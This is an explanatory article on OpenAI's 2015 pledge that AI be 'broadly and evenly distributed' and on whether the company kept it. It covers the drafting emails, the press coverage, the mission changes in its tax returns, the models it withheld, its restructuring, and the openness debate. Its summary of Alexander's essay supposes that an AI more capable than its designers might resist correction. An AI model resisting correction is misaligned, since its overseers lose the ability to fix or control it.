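# OpenAI's 2015 pledge that AI be "broadly and evenly distributed"

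## How the sentence was written and how the press quoted it

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT. It started as a nonprofit research laboratory, announced on 11 December 2015 in a blog post titled "Introducing OpenAI". In a sentence near the top, the founders wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and, "in the spirit of ...". A decade later, OpenAI is a business worth roughly $730 billion, according to Fortune (2026). People who argue over whether it has kept to its founding purpose cite that sentence.

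"Pledge" is a convenient name for the sentence but slightly too strong. Its main verb is "believe", and the founders were saying how they thought things ought to be. They did not specify what would count as distributing AI or who would be responsible for doing it.

### The post of 11 December 2015

Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever "and the OpenAI team" signed the post, which is still on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015). Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe and took the same role at OpenAI. Sutskever came from Google to be research director. The co-chairs were Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Both worked on the text, but neither is named in the byline.

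OpenAI was a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders and could not pay out profits. Its goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders incorporated it in Delaware as a corporation "not organized for the private gain of any person", according to the incorporation papers quoted in PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*.

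The nonprofit form was less settled beforehand than the post might suggest. OpenAI (2024) points out in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* that Musk questioned it in November 2015. On 20 November he told Altman that "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better, a C corp being an ordinary American company. But in another email that month he asked for an "independent, pure play 501c3", the tax code's term for a charity, so his early emails support both positions.

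Besides the pledge, Brockman and Sutskever made several undertakings of varying firmness:

- OpenAI would aim "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders".
- It would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code".
- It would share its patents, if it had any, with the world.
- It would collaborate freely with other institutions, and it expected to work with companies "to research and deploy new technologies".

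The promise on patents is unconditional, but the post only encourages staff to publish, which leaves room for unpublished work. The terms "open source" and "open weights" do not appear in the post, though readers then and since have taken the company's name to mean one or the other. Anyone may use, study and change open source material, which in AI can include the code, the data and the trained model. Open weights is a narrower term, meaning that the developer lets people download a trained model's numerical parameters but may keep the data and the training code. Brockman and Sutskever listed papers, blog posts and code, but did not mention trained models.

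The founders also did not use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which now dominates discussion of the company. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work; OpenAI (2025), in a court filing, defines it as AI "with the ability to outperform humans". In the post, the founders instead wrote of "human-level AI" and forecast that, in the extreme case, AI systems would reach human performance "on virtually every intellectual task". They found it hard to fathom how much such AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society "if built or used ...". They wanted a leading research institution to exist when such AI came within reach, one that would put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

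Nine funders, including Musk, Altman, Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon Web Services, had together committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. Musk had suggested the size of the figure. On 22 November he told Brockman that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and he offered to cover whatever the others did not provide. OpenAI (2024) reports in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* that the nonprofit actually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. In the 2025 filing, OpenAI describes the $1 billion as a pledge by Musk alone, whereas the post attributes it to the whole group. Musk's offer to cover any shortfall partly reconciles the two accounts.

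### The fear of a single owner

OpenAI launched with a statement about distribution largely because of Google. In 2014 Google had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis that was openly trying to build general AI, and OpenAI's founders worried about what would follow if DeepMind succeeded first.

On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was coming anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, with the technology belonging to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he sent a fuller plan, which Hayden Field summarises in The Verge's running list of trial exhibits, *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which Altman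 described as "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Musk replied, "Agree on all."

By November Musk was writing of "strong AI distributed widely to humanity". He proposed the name Freemind to contrast with DeepMind and what he called its "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* also reports the name. In court in April 2026, Musk again described OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and recounted a quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page. His testimony would be weak evidence on its own, since he is suing the company and was speaking more than ten years after the events. The emails support it, and are stronger evidence because nobody was preparing a case when they were written. PC Gamer, which went through the exhibits, describes almost everyone involved as obsessed with Hassabis.

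Musk gave his own short version of the pledge in April 2016, when a New York Times columnist's assistant asked for a comment on AI. He wrote to his chief of staff that the wise course was to ensure that AI's power "is widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

The people who made the pledge feared concentrated power and saw distribution as the remedy. The sentence was therefore about power from the start, and only secondarily about sharing research, which was one possible way to keep power spread out.

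### The drafts of 8 December

The emails, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit, show part of the drafting. Brockman had an early version of the post by 22 November and sent Musk a link. Brockman wanted wording that would appeal to researchers and turn the field's conversation towards "humanity winning", whichever group or company was ahead. Musk liked the draft but wanted it to appeal more to the general public, whose support he thought valuable.

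At 9:29 on the morning of 8 December, three days before the launch, Musk sent Altman three paragraphs he had written for the opening of the release, warning that this part would be "what everyone reads and what the press mostly quotes". He added that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent and that he was not sure Brockman understood this. Altman sent back a revision at 10:34, but the published version differs from both.

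| | Musk, 9:29 am | Altman, 10:34 am | Launch wording, 11 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading AI | "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible" | "disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible", now in a separate sentence | AI "broadly and evenly distributed" |
| Whose wills | "all individual human wills" | "individual human wills" | "individual human wills" |
| Concentration | power "not overly concentrated" | AI not "concentrated in the hands of the few" | no mention |
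| Direction | "the future desired by the sum of humanity" | no mention | no mention |
| Limit | what is possible | what is possible | what is "possible safely" |

Musk's sentence describes a policy of disseminating technology, which he called the "underlying philosophy of our company". The policy was meant to keep the power of digital intelligence from becoming "overly" concentrated and to help it evolve towards what humanity as a whole wanted. The word "overly" allows for some concentration.

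Altman split Musk's version in two. He moved dissemination up into a sentence about what OpenAI could focus on because it had no financial obligations, which made it more an opportunity than a philosophy. The rest became a belief about AI in general. This belief is stricter than Musk's in one respect, since without "overly" it says AI should not be in the hands of the few at all. It is also less ambitious, because Altman cut the references to the sum of humanity and its desired future.

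The reference to disseminating technology is gone from the opening of the published text, and the sentence that had included it now ends with a focus on "a positive human impact". This is probably the most consequential edit of the three days, because a company that disseminates AI technology gives people the technology itself, or something close to it, whereas AI that is "broadly distributed" might reach them either as software they own or as a service they rent from whoever runs the computers.

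The change from a negative to a positive also affects which distributions of AI would satisfy the sentence. If two hundred large companies had powerful AI and nobody else did, one could argue that this satisfied Altman's draft, because two hundred is not "the few". It would plainly fail the published sentence, which includes "evenly", a word in neither draft. Breadth is how many people have AI, and evenness is how equally it is shared among them. If a billion people use a weak system while its maker keeps a much stronger one, AI is broadly but not evenly distributed. The published wording is therefore more demanding than either draft about how AI is distributed, but looser about what OpenAI itself must do.

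The word "safely" was also new, though Altman had raised the concern earlier. His June plan had made safety "a first-class requirement". In October he proposed a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, and in November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before any technology that might endanger humanity was released. In June Altman thought the distributed future was the safest one, but the launch wording makes safety a limit on distribution, which implies that past some point wider distribution becomes unsafe. The first warnings that wide release could itself be dangerous came within a week of the launch.

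The emails do not show who wrote the pledge's final words. Field judges that the finished text stays close to Musk's original, which is fair for much of the opening. The statement of the goal, the phrase "the spirit of liberty" and the idea of extending human wills are all nearly his. Field's judgment fits the pledge less well, because the wording from "We believe" up to "liberty" matches Altman's reply word for word, and the rest is in neither man's draft. Both men had used the word "distributed" earlier in the year. Brockman and Sutskever signed the post and had been working on their own version since November, so either could have written the ending.

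Altman wrote the sentence containing the line about disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible, but the phrase had been in Musk's email an hour earlier. Press accounts of the trial have been slightly imprecise about this. PC Gamer, for example, credits Altman with adding the line.

A smaller edit shows the same care for the audience. Both drafts warned recruits that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer", which the published post replaced with "the work is difficult".

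### With and without "safely"

The sentence exists in two wordings. The launch wording ends "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's website today it ends "as possible".

The post OpenAI first published clearly used the longer form. On launch day, Conn (2015) reproduced the entire post in *OpenAI Announced* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. Durusau (2015) copied it into *Introducing OpenAI*, a post on a personal blog, at 11:55 that night. Both copies include "safely", as do the news reports that appeared within minutes and hours of the announcement.

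It is harder to establish when "safely" was dropped. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), a news item dated 11 December, already has "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It is imperfect evidence, since the quotation joins two distant parts of the post in reverse order, and its writer might also have trimmed the ending. The date could also be that of the news rather than the text. Six days after the launch, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander used the same shorter form, again after an ellipsis, in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on the blog Slate Star Codex. Future Timeline (2015), however, still had "safely" on 16 December, though it may have taken the line from earlier coverage.

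Both short quotations omit "is" as well as "safely" from the launch wording and match today's page exactly, which favours an early edit. Two writers could have misquoted the launch wording in the same way, or Alexander could have copied the earlier item, but it seems likelier that OpenAI changed the page in its first week. OpenAI has certainly edited the page at some point after the launch, since the Twitter handle at the bottom was @open_ai in the 2015 copies and is now @OpenAI. But no source dates the removal of "safely" or gives a reason for it.

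If the edit did come that early, it is not evidence about OpenAI's turn to business years later. It still changes the pledge's meaning. The launch wording allows for withholding a dangerous system. In the current wording, possibility is the only stated limit on distribution, so someone who withholds such a system has to argue that unsafe distribution is not really possible, or rely on the post's separate remark about the damage AI could do.

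### The line in the press

Musk had guessed correctly what reporters would quote. Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* appeared moments after the post, and its first quotation from OpenAI was the full pledge. It described the venture as partly an effort to "power-check" the development of AI, which is close to what the founders had been saying privately to each other. 9to5Google quoted the pledge the same day.

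On 12 December the news agency AFP brought the pledge to a much wider readership. *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (AFP, 2015) placed the sentence after a paragraph on Musk's fears and "Terminator"-type killer robots, and noted that Sutskever had co-signed the statement. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* joined the pledge to the sentence about benefiting humanity, so the two read as a single mission. Both articles present the pledge in the context of the dangers of very powerful AI, and neither mentions Google as the prospective owner of such AI.

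Other reporters left the sentence out and paraphrased the post, and their paraphrases tended to make OpenAI's commitments firmer and more open than the post did. Fortune (2015) reported on launch day that any advances would be made publicly available, but Brockman and Sutskever had only encouraged publication. Three days later Lashinsky (2015), in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, called the post a "manifesto" and described a plan to fund research "for non-commercial uses that can be widely shared". The post has no such restriction, and Brockman and Sutskever expected to deploy technology together with companies. The Kurzweil Library's subheading included "open-sourcing AI development".

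The founders' interviews encouraged this. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy, in a conversation the Future of Life Institute reprinted within Alexander's essay, "we want AI to be widespread". He thought having many AIs rather than a small number was probably good, as was tying AI to "an extension of individual human will". He believed the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

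In an article for Wired that December, Cade Metz conveyed the pledge's idea through Altman's phrase "usable by everyone" rather than quoting the pledge itself. Metz also questioned the founders' motives.

In *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* (2015), Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, argued that published algorithms would not be enough to open the benefits of AI to everyone, because everyone would also need "a source of high-quality data". He compared algorithms to recipes and data to ingredients. Most companies' machine learning is not very complicated, he argued, and Google's and Facebook's systems make money because they are fed vast amounts of data. The post covers papers, code and patents but does not mention data. This is a real gap, because two people with the same code and very different data do not have AI "evenly" in any useful sense.

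Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, raised a different worry in comments reproduced by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015). OpenAI aimed at a good outcome for all, he said, "but who gets to define what the good outcome is?" Some of its backers were known for libertarian views that the wider public might not share. Musk's first draft had included a partial answer, a line about the future desired by the sum of humanity, but that line was gone within about an hour.

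## The case that OpenAI abandoned the pledge

In January 2024 the American consumer group Public Citizen (2024) urged California's attorney general to consider whether he should seek to dissolve OpenAI's nonprofit. Fifteen months later, a group of legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees argued in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) against the company's planned restructuring, which they said would move control of AGI from a charity to a for-profit enterprise. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, discussed the company's stated mission in February 2026. Musk has also sued OpenAI.

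Each critic makes only part of this case. Together, they argue that OpenAI raised its first money as a charity that wanted AI spread widely, then kept its best models private, sold access to them, gave investors and staff most of the ownership, and finally removed wide distribution from its official mission. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### The mission in the tax returns

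American nonprofits must describe their mission in a yearly tax return, Form 990. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's statements for 2016 to 2024. He notes that the wording has legal weight because the tax authority can use it to judge whether a nonprofit is sticking to its mission and deserves its tax exemption.

| Return for | What OpenAI changed | Distribution clause |
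|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | First wording | AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" |
| 2018, 2019 | Cut the wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities" | Kept |
| 2020 | Cut "as a whole" after "humanity" | Kept |
| 2021 | Replaced helping the world build safe AI with developing and deploying it | Kept |
| 2022, 2023 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" | Kept |
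| 2024 | Cut the statement to one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity | Cut |

The clause in the right-hand column is already weaker than the pledge. In 2015 the founders wanted AI itself to be broadly and evenly distributed, but in the first return OpenAI promised only to spread AI's benefits. A patient whose doctor uses AI benefits from it without having any AI, and a single company could in principle own all the world's AI and share the benefits generously. An early mission page on OpenAI's website, from when OpenAI had 60 researchers and engineers, has the same wording about the benefits of AGI.

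This was arguably the biggest retreat from the pledge. OpenAI made it while it was a small nonprofit with nothing to sell, so critics can't blame it on investors, as some do with the later changes.

The next two substantive edits fit the critics' account better. In its return for 2018, OpenAI dropped its stated wish to share its plans and capabilities. It probably wrote that return in 2019, the year it first held back a model. In the 2021 return, it changed its stated aim from helping "the world" build safe AI to building and deploying it itself. That change matters for distribution because the new wording mentions only one builder instead of many.

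The distribution clause survived both edits and was still in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, which Altman signed on 13 November 2024. It was missing from the return for 2024, which he signed on 17 November 2025, twenty days after the company completed its restructuring. The timing suggests that the clause's removal and the restructuring may be connected.

However, OpenAI had already stated the 2024 return's version of its mission in public. In March 2019, *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) gave the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", so for more than five years OpenAI had one mission in public and a longer one in its tax returns. The 2024 return may simply have brought the two into line. OpenAI also kept some of the old language in that return's list of the year's accomplishments, which mentions making AI's benefit "widely available and broadly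 beneficial" and AI that "safely benefits humanity", but has no equivalent of "evenly".

Most of the attention went to the removal of "safely". Ebrahim noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word, along with the phrase about being "unconstrained" by a need for financial return. He thinks the changes "explicitly signal" that OpenAI now ranks profits above the safety of its products. He does not discuss the distribution clause, which OpenAI removed in the same edit. Gioino (2026), who reported the criticism for Fortune in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, mistakenly wrote that "safely" had been in every earlier filing. OpenAI added it only in the return for 2022, although it had referred to "safe AI technology" from the start.

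The "safely" that OpenAI deleted from its tax returns is also separate from the one in the 2015 blog post, where the word limited distribution. In the tax returns, it described how AI should benefit humanity, and it appeared in two returns.

OpenAI (2024) wrote that its words and approach changed "to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity" in *Why OpenAI’s structure must evolve to advance our mission*, published on 27 December 2024, to explain why it had rephrased its mission in 2019. Gioino presents this line as a reply to the criticism, but it predates Ebrahim's article by more than a year. It is still the nearest thing to a reply, and it is reasonable up to a point, because an organisation can change its methods without changing its purpose. But "benefiting humanity" is compatible with almost any arrangement, including a single benevolent owner, while the distribution clause ruled some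 arrangements out.

### The models OpenAI withheld

On its early mission page, OpenAI also set a standard for its own secrecy. It said it would "not keep information private for private benefit", but expected in the long term to create formal processes for keeping technologies private "when there are safety concerns". Readers can apply this standard to the models OpenAI withheld by checking whether the reason it gave was safety or private benefit.

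In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It published a paper and a small version but held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, saying that people might use it to generate fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers thought the fears were exaggerated. Even so, OpenAI delayed the full release for safety reasons and only by nine months, so GPT-2 is poor evidence that it had abandoned the pledge.

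GPT-3 is better evidence. In 2020 OpenAI described the model in a paper but did not release its parameters. Customers instead paid to use it through an API, sending text to OpenAI's computers and getting the model's output back. OpenAI said at the time that the income would pay for research, that few people had the hardware to run so large a model, and that it could cut off anyone who misused the service. In its 2024 account, OpenAI puts the money first, saying that to raise more capital it "needed to demonstrate that our technology could generate revenue before reaching AGI", and so it built its first product. In 2019, only a year before GPT-3, OpenAI had said in *OpenAI LP* that it would focus on new technologies, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make a return only once it had created safe AGI.

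In September 2020 OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion the year before. Microsoft could work with the underlying model. Other customers could still use GPT-3, but only through an API that OpenAI could reprice, restrict or withdraw. This difference in access is hard to reconcile with a pledge to distribute AI "evenly".

When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI withheld the science as well. Its technical report covered the model's test results at length but left out its size, design, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as the reasons. Sutskever, who had signed the 2015 post, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason for the time being. He also said that the company had been wrong to share so openly, because it would make no sense to open-source AI once it became extremely powerful.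 He changed his mind about openness on principle, but in citing competition he came close to admitting that OpenAI was keeping information private for private benefit, which it had said it would not do. OpenAI nevertheless listed the GPT-4 report among the nonprofit's achievements in its 2023 return, as an example of publishing "widely-impactful research".

OpenAI has kept the parameters of its leading models private ever since, though it has released some open-weight models. It also distributes the closed ones unevenly:

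- **By price.** In December 2024 OpenAI introduced a $200-a-month ChatGPT plan with a stronger version of its reasoning model o1 than the $20 plan offered. In its return for that year, OpenAI cites free access to o1-mini, a "faster, cheaper" model, as proof of its commitment to wide availability.
- **By vetting.** It showed its video model Sora to selected experts for testing before the public could use it, according to the same return. In April 2025 it began asking some developers for government identification before they could use its most advanced models through the API.
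- **By contract.** Microsoft has access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI models, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Vetting is the easiest of these to defend, at least under the launch wording, which included "safely". Price tiers are ordinary business, and a company that has to pay for its computers could hardly give everyone unlimited use of its largest model. Microsoft's privileged access recalls the founders' fear of Google, but it is a milder case because Microsoft does not control OpenAI and many other people use the models. In *Our principles*, from 2026, OpenAI says its goal is to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", which promises broad distribution but does not mention even distribution.

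### Who owns OpenAI and who controls it

Ownership affects how broadly and evenly AI is distributed, although the 2015 pledge did not mention shares in the company. The owners receive much of the financial benefit of AI, and whoever controls the company decides who gets to use the models.

OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing and did not think donations could supply them, so in 2019 it took its first outside investors through OpenAI LP, a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit's board. It called this compromise a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit. To show how high this cap was, TechCrunch noted that someone who invested $10 million would reach it only after making $1 billion. Later investors negotiated their own caps, and by 2021 Altman was describing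 the figure as "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

The cap was a way to distribute the benefits of AI if it became extremely valuable, the scenario that mattered most to the founders. OpenAI expected that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees.

Investors came to want ordinary shares. Ebrahim notes that a $6.6 billion funding round in late 2024 would have turned into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* quotes another argument, which Altman made in May 2025, that the capped structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". If many companies build AGI, no single company is likely to capture most of its value, so the cap matters less.

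On 28 October 2025 OpenAI converted the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its claim on all returns above the caps for about 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion. Taylor (2025) explained for the board in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation would receive more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone.

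A simplified example shows what the Foundation gave up. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, with returns capped at ten times that amount, and OpenAI eventually had $1 trillion in profits to distribute. Under the cap, investors would have received $100 billion and the nonprofit $900 billion. With 26% of the shares, the nonprofit gets $260 billion. If profits were only $100 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap but gets $26 billion from its shares. The two arrangements give it the same amount when profits are about $135 billion. The Foundation is therefore better off if OpenAI does moderately well, but much worse off if it succeeds on the scale its founders imagined. For critics who care about how the benefits of AGI are shared, this is probably the strongest point in the case.

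After the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47% or so. Microsoft's accounts for March 2026 still showed a stake of about 27% (om.co, *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI*, 2026). At about that time, OpenAI agreed to raise another $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round*, 2026). If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's 26% stake would shrink to about 22%, before counting any shares it is still owed. But $35 billion of Amazon's money depends on later events, such as OpenAI going public. A table of shareholders with more exact figures has circulated, but The VC Corner notes that it is labelled "estimated/reconstructed". Stakes may have been diluted further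 since, because OpenAI was reportedly raising $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

*We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Catherine Bracy and Orson Aguilar, 2026) explains that a separate Class N share gives the OpenAI Foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board. The Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake in ordinary shares and still have that power. Bracy and Aguilar belong to a coalition critical of OpenAI, so they had no reason to make the arrangement look better than it is. Ebrahim is therefore mistaken to conclude from the 26% stake that the nonprofit "has given up nearly three-quarters of its control over the company", a claim Gioino repeats. Ebrahim himself mentions later in the same article that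 the Foundation appoints every member of the company's board.

Critics can claim some credit for OpenAI's decision to keep its nonprofit in control. Under the plan OpenAI described in December 2024, the new corporation would have run and controlled the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health care and education. OpenAI announced the decision in May 2025, and Taylor says the company made several changes after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

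Ebrahim has a better argument about how the Foundation will use its power. All but one of the directors sit on both boards, so the people supervising the company are mostly its own directors. The Foundation can halt a release it considers dangerous, but neither organisation's mission mentions safety, which he thinks will make it hard to hold the directors to account. The same reasoning applies to distribution now that the clause is gone. The board could let OpenAI reserve its best models for a few large customers without obviously breaking the one-sentence mission, provided it could argue that humanity benefited in the end.

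Ebrahim prefers to compare OpenAI with Health Net, a Californian nonprofit health insurer that became a for-profit company in 1992. Regulators required Health Net to transfer 80% of its equity to a separate health foundation. The OpenAI Foundation got about a third of that proportion, though of a far more valuable company. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, but that figure is a poor guide to what it will eventually distribute because it received the shares only in late October.

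## The case that OpenAI kept the pledge, and the objection that it was unsafe

OpenAI replies that its critics have confused the promise with one way of keeping it. It argues that the founders promised people the use and benefit of AI, and that publishing every model was a method they could drop. In its 2024 answer to Musk, OpenAI wrote that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI" and pointed to the free version of ChatGPT.

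A stronger version of OpenAI's argument is that the pledge is about extending people's wills, and a chatbot that works on a cheap phone does that for far more people than a file of model parameters they can't run. OpenAI sold GPT-3 as a service to earn income and to be able to cut off misusers. Those reasons also fit this reading, since paying customers help fund the free version. Because the launch wording includes "safely", keeping models private might even serve it better than publishing them would.

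### What the founders said about openness in 2016

The best early evidence for this defence is an email of 2 January 2016, in which Sutskever told Musk, Altman and Brockman that OpenAI should become less open as it neared its goal. He took the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

OpenAI quoted the email only up to this point in the main text of its 2024 post. Sutskever had gone on to say that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". The omitted words support OpenAI's claim that openness was a means to an end, but they are also embarrassing because one of the ends was hiring. Researchers who turned down higher pay to join an open laboratory may not have realised that its research director already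 expected it to become less open.

In March 2016 a Wired fact-checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted an answer and showed it to Musk, who replied, "Sounds good." Brockman wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. In all cases, he wrote, OpenAI would be giving away "all the benefits of all of our research", and he wanted these to go to the world rather than to any one institution.

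Brockman's draft allows some secrecy, but it also promises more than OpenAI has delivered. OpenAI charges for its best models and belongs mostly to investors and staff, so it is not giving away all the benefits of its research. It can't easily use the draft to defend its secrecy while ignoring what the draft promises.

These emails were also private. At the launch, the public had only the founders' interviews and the post, in which OpenAI said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish. In the interviews, Altman was much less guarded than Sutskever. He told Levy, in an exchange that Slate Star Codex reproduced, that he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone". He made no exception there for dangerous systems. Since Altman helped write the pledge, this is about the most direct evidence against OpenAI's present reading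 of it.

Within weeks of the launch, Altman's colleagues qualified his promise. Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers, told an interviewer that OpenAI was "not obligated to share everything" and that its name was in that sense a misnomer. In a Reddit question-and-answer session in January 2016, which Futurism reprinted, Sutskever defined the name much as he had in his email. He wrote that if a discovery made it easy to build something malicious, OpenAI would be "extremely thoughtful about how to distribute the result". Brockman wrote that only the mission was immutable and "Everything else is a tactic". Anyone who followed the company closely could therefore have known within about a month that its openness was conditional.

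The conditions were fairly specific, however. Brockman told Reddit users that safety would come first if it conflicted irreconcilably with openness. He could imagine writing proprietary code for a company, but "only as very rare exceptions" and only where people outside that company would benefit exceptionally. He also promised to be open about any change of approach, unless disclosing it would be unsafe. Neither he nor Sutskever suggested that OpenAI might keep its main models private to raise money or stay ahead of competitors. Their statements justify holding back GPT-2 for a few months, but are a much weaker defence of GPT-3's exclusive licence to Microsoft.

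### The essay that Sutskever was answering

In his January email, Sutskever was responding to the argument that openness was dangerous. An unnamed correspondent had sent Musk a link to Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?*, with a warning that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues.

Alexander begins his Slate Star Codex essay with an imaginary history. In the 1920s a group of rich and learned people fear that the first country to build an atomic bomb will rule the world. Their physicists invent a bomb that needs no uranium and can be made by anyone from car parts, but a slight mistake in building it destroys a hemisphere. The group sends instructions to every household so that no country can monopolise the bomb, and within a week people have blown up both hemispheres.

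His argument about AI has four steps:

1. Some developers will test an AI for as long as it takes to be confident that it is safe, and others won't bother. Alexander calls them Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race.
2. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join the careful side and give it a lead. Publishing their work hands the lead to Dr. Amoral, and the most careless developer then sets the pace.
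3. AI might go from far below human level to far above it within weeks, which Alexander calls a "hard takeoff". Evolution took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, he writes, but people needed only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. After a jump that fast, nobody else would have time to use their own AI as a counterweight.
4. Perhaps nobody could control the result. Researchers call it the control problem to make an AI do what its designers mean, and an AI more capable than its designers might resist correction. They would need to do careful work while the AI was still weak, and publishing takes away the time for it.

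Alexander thought monopoly was a modest danger by comparison. He argued that governments break up monopolies, that people can copy software almost for free, and that a world where the rich have better AI is far less bad than human extinction. He conceded that if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, OpenAI's approach made the most sense.

His argument therefore depends heavily on speed. Over the past decade, AI has improved through a long series of models, and several companies have stayed close behind one another. That is closer to his slow case. But Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expect AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress "within the next few years" (*Built for broad benefit*, 2026). If they are right, the past decade is a poor guide to what comes next.

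The risk of publishing a design also depends on who has the hardware to run it. Dr. Amoral, in Alexander's story, already has a supercomputer. Sutskever noticed this assumption, and in his email described the danger as someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware". Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, also answered Alexander by pointing to how much computing the first human-level AI would require. If few people can run a published design, publishing it is less dangerous than Alexander feared, but it also does less to spread power.

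### Racing, and Altman's reply

People who study AI risk often use "racing" to describe developers skimping on safety to finish first. Miles Brundage, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, raised this problem with Metz in Wired's coverage of the launch. A later essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, argues that OpenAI's existence encouraged racing and so worsened the danger its founders feared. According to the essay, OpenAI made DeepMind more dangerous by becoming a credible rival, and by sharing its results it was helping to create more rivals who might care less about safety.

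In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that openness would put more developers near the front when very advanced AI arrives, because developers who all have the same algorithms differ mainly in their computing power and data. He uses "openness" mostly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing scientific ideas freely.

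Suppose, he writes, that making an AI safe takes six months of work after the rest is finished. A developer with a two-year lead could do this work and still finish first, but one whose rival is a month behind would have to give up first place. The same goes for safeguards that make an AI run a hundred times slower. A larger field also makes it more likely that at least one developer will go ahead without safeguards. In an invented example where each developer independently has a 5% chance of skipping them, the chance that at least one does is about 14% with three developers and 64% with twenty.

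Bostrom agrees with OpenAI's founders that openness makes it less likely that a small group will capture the future. But openness would not spread power evenly. Once algorithms are free, computing power matters more, and influence over AI may follow existing wealth and political power. He still expects openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, and thinks developers should probably be open about safety methods and goals in the long term too. He worries mainly about openness in code, science and perhaps capabilities. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that AI safety researchers disagreed among themselves, because many also feared concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values.

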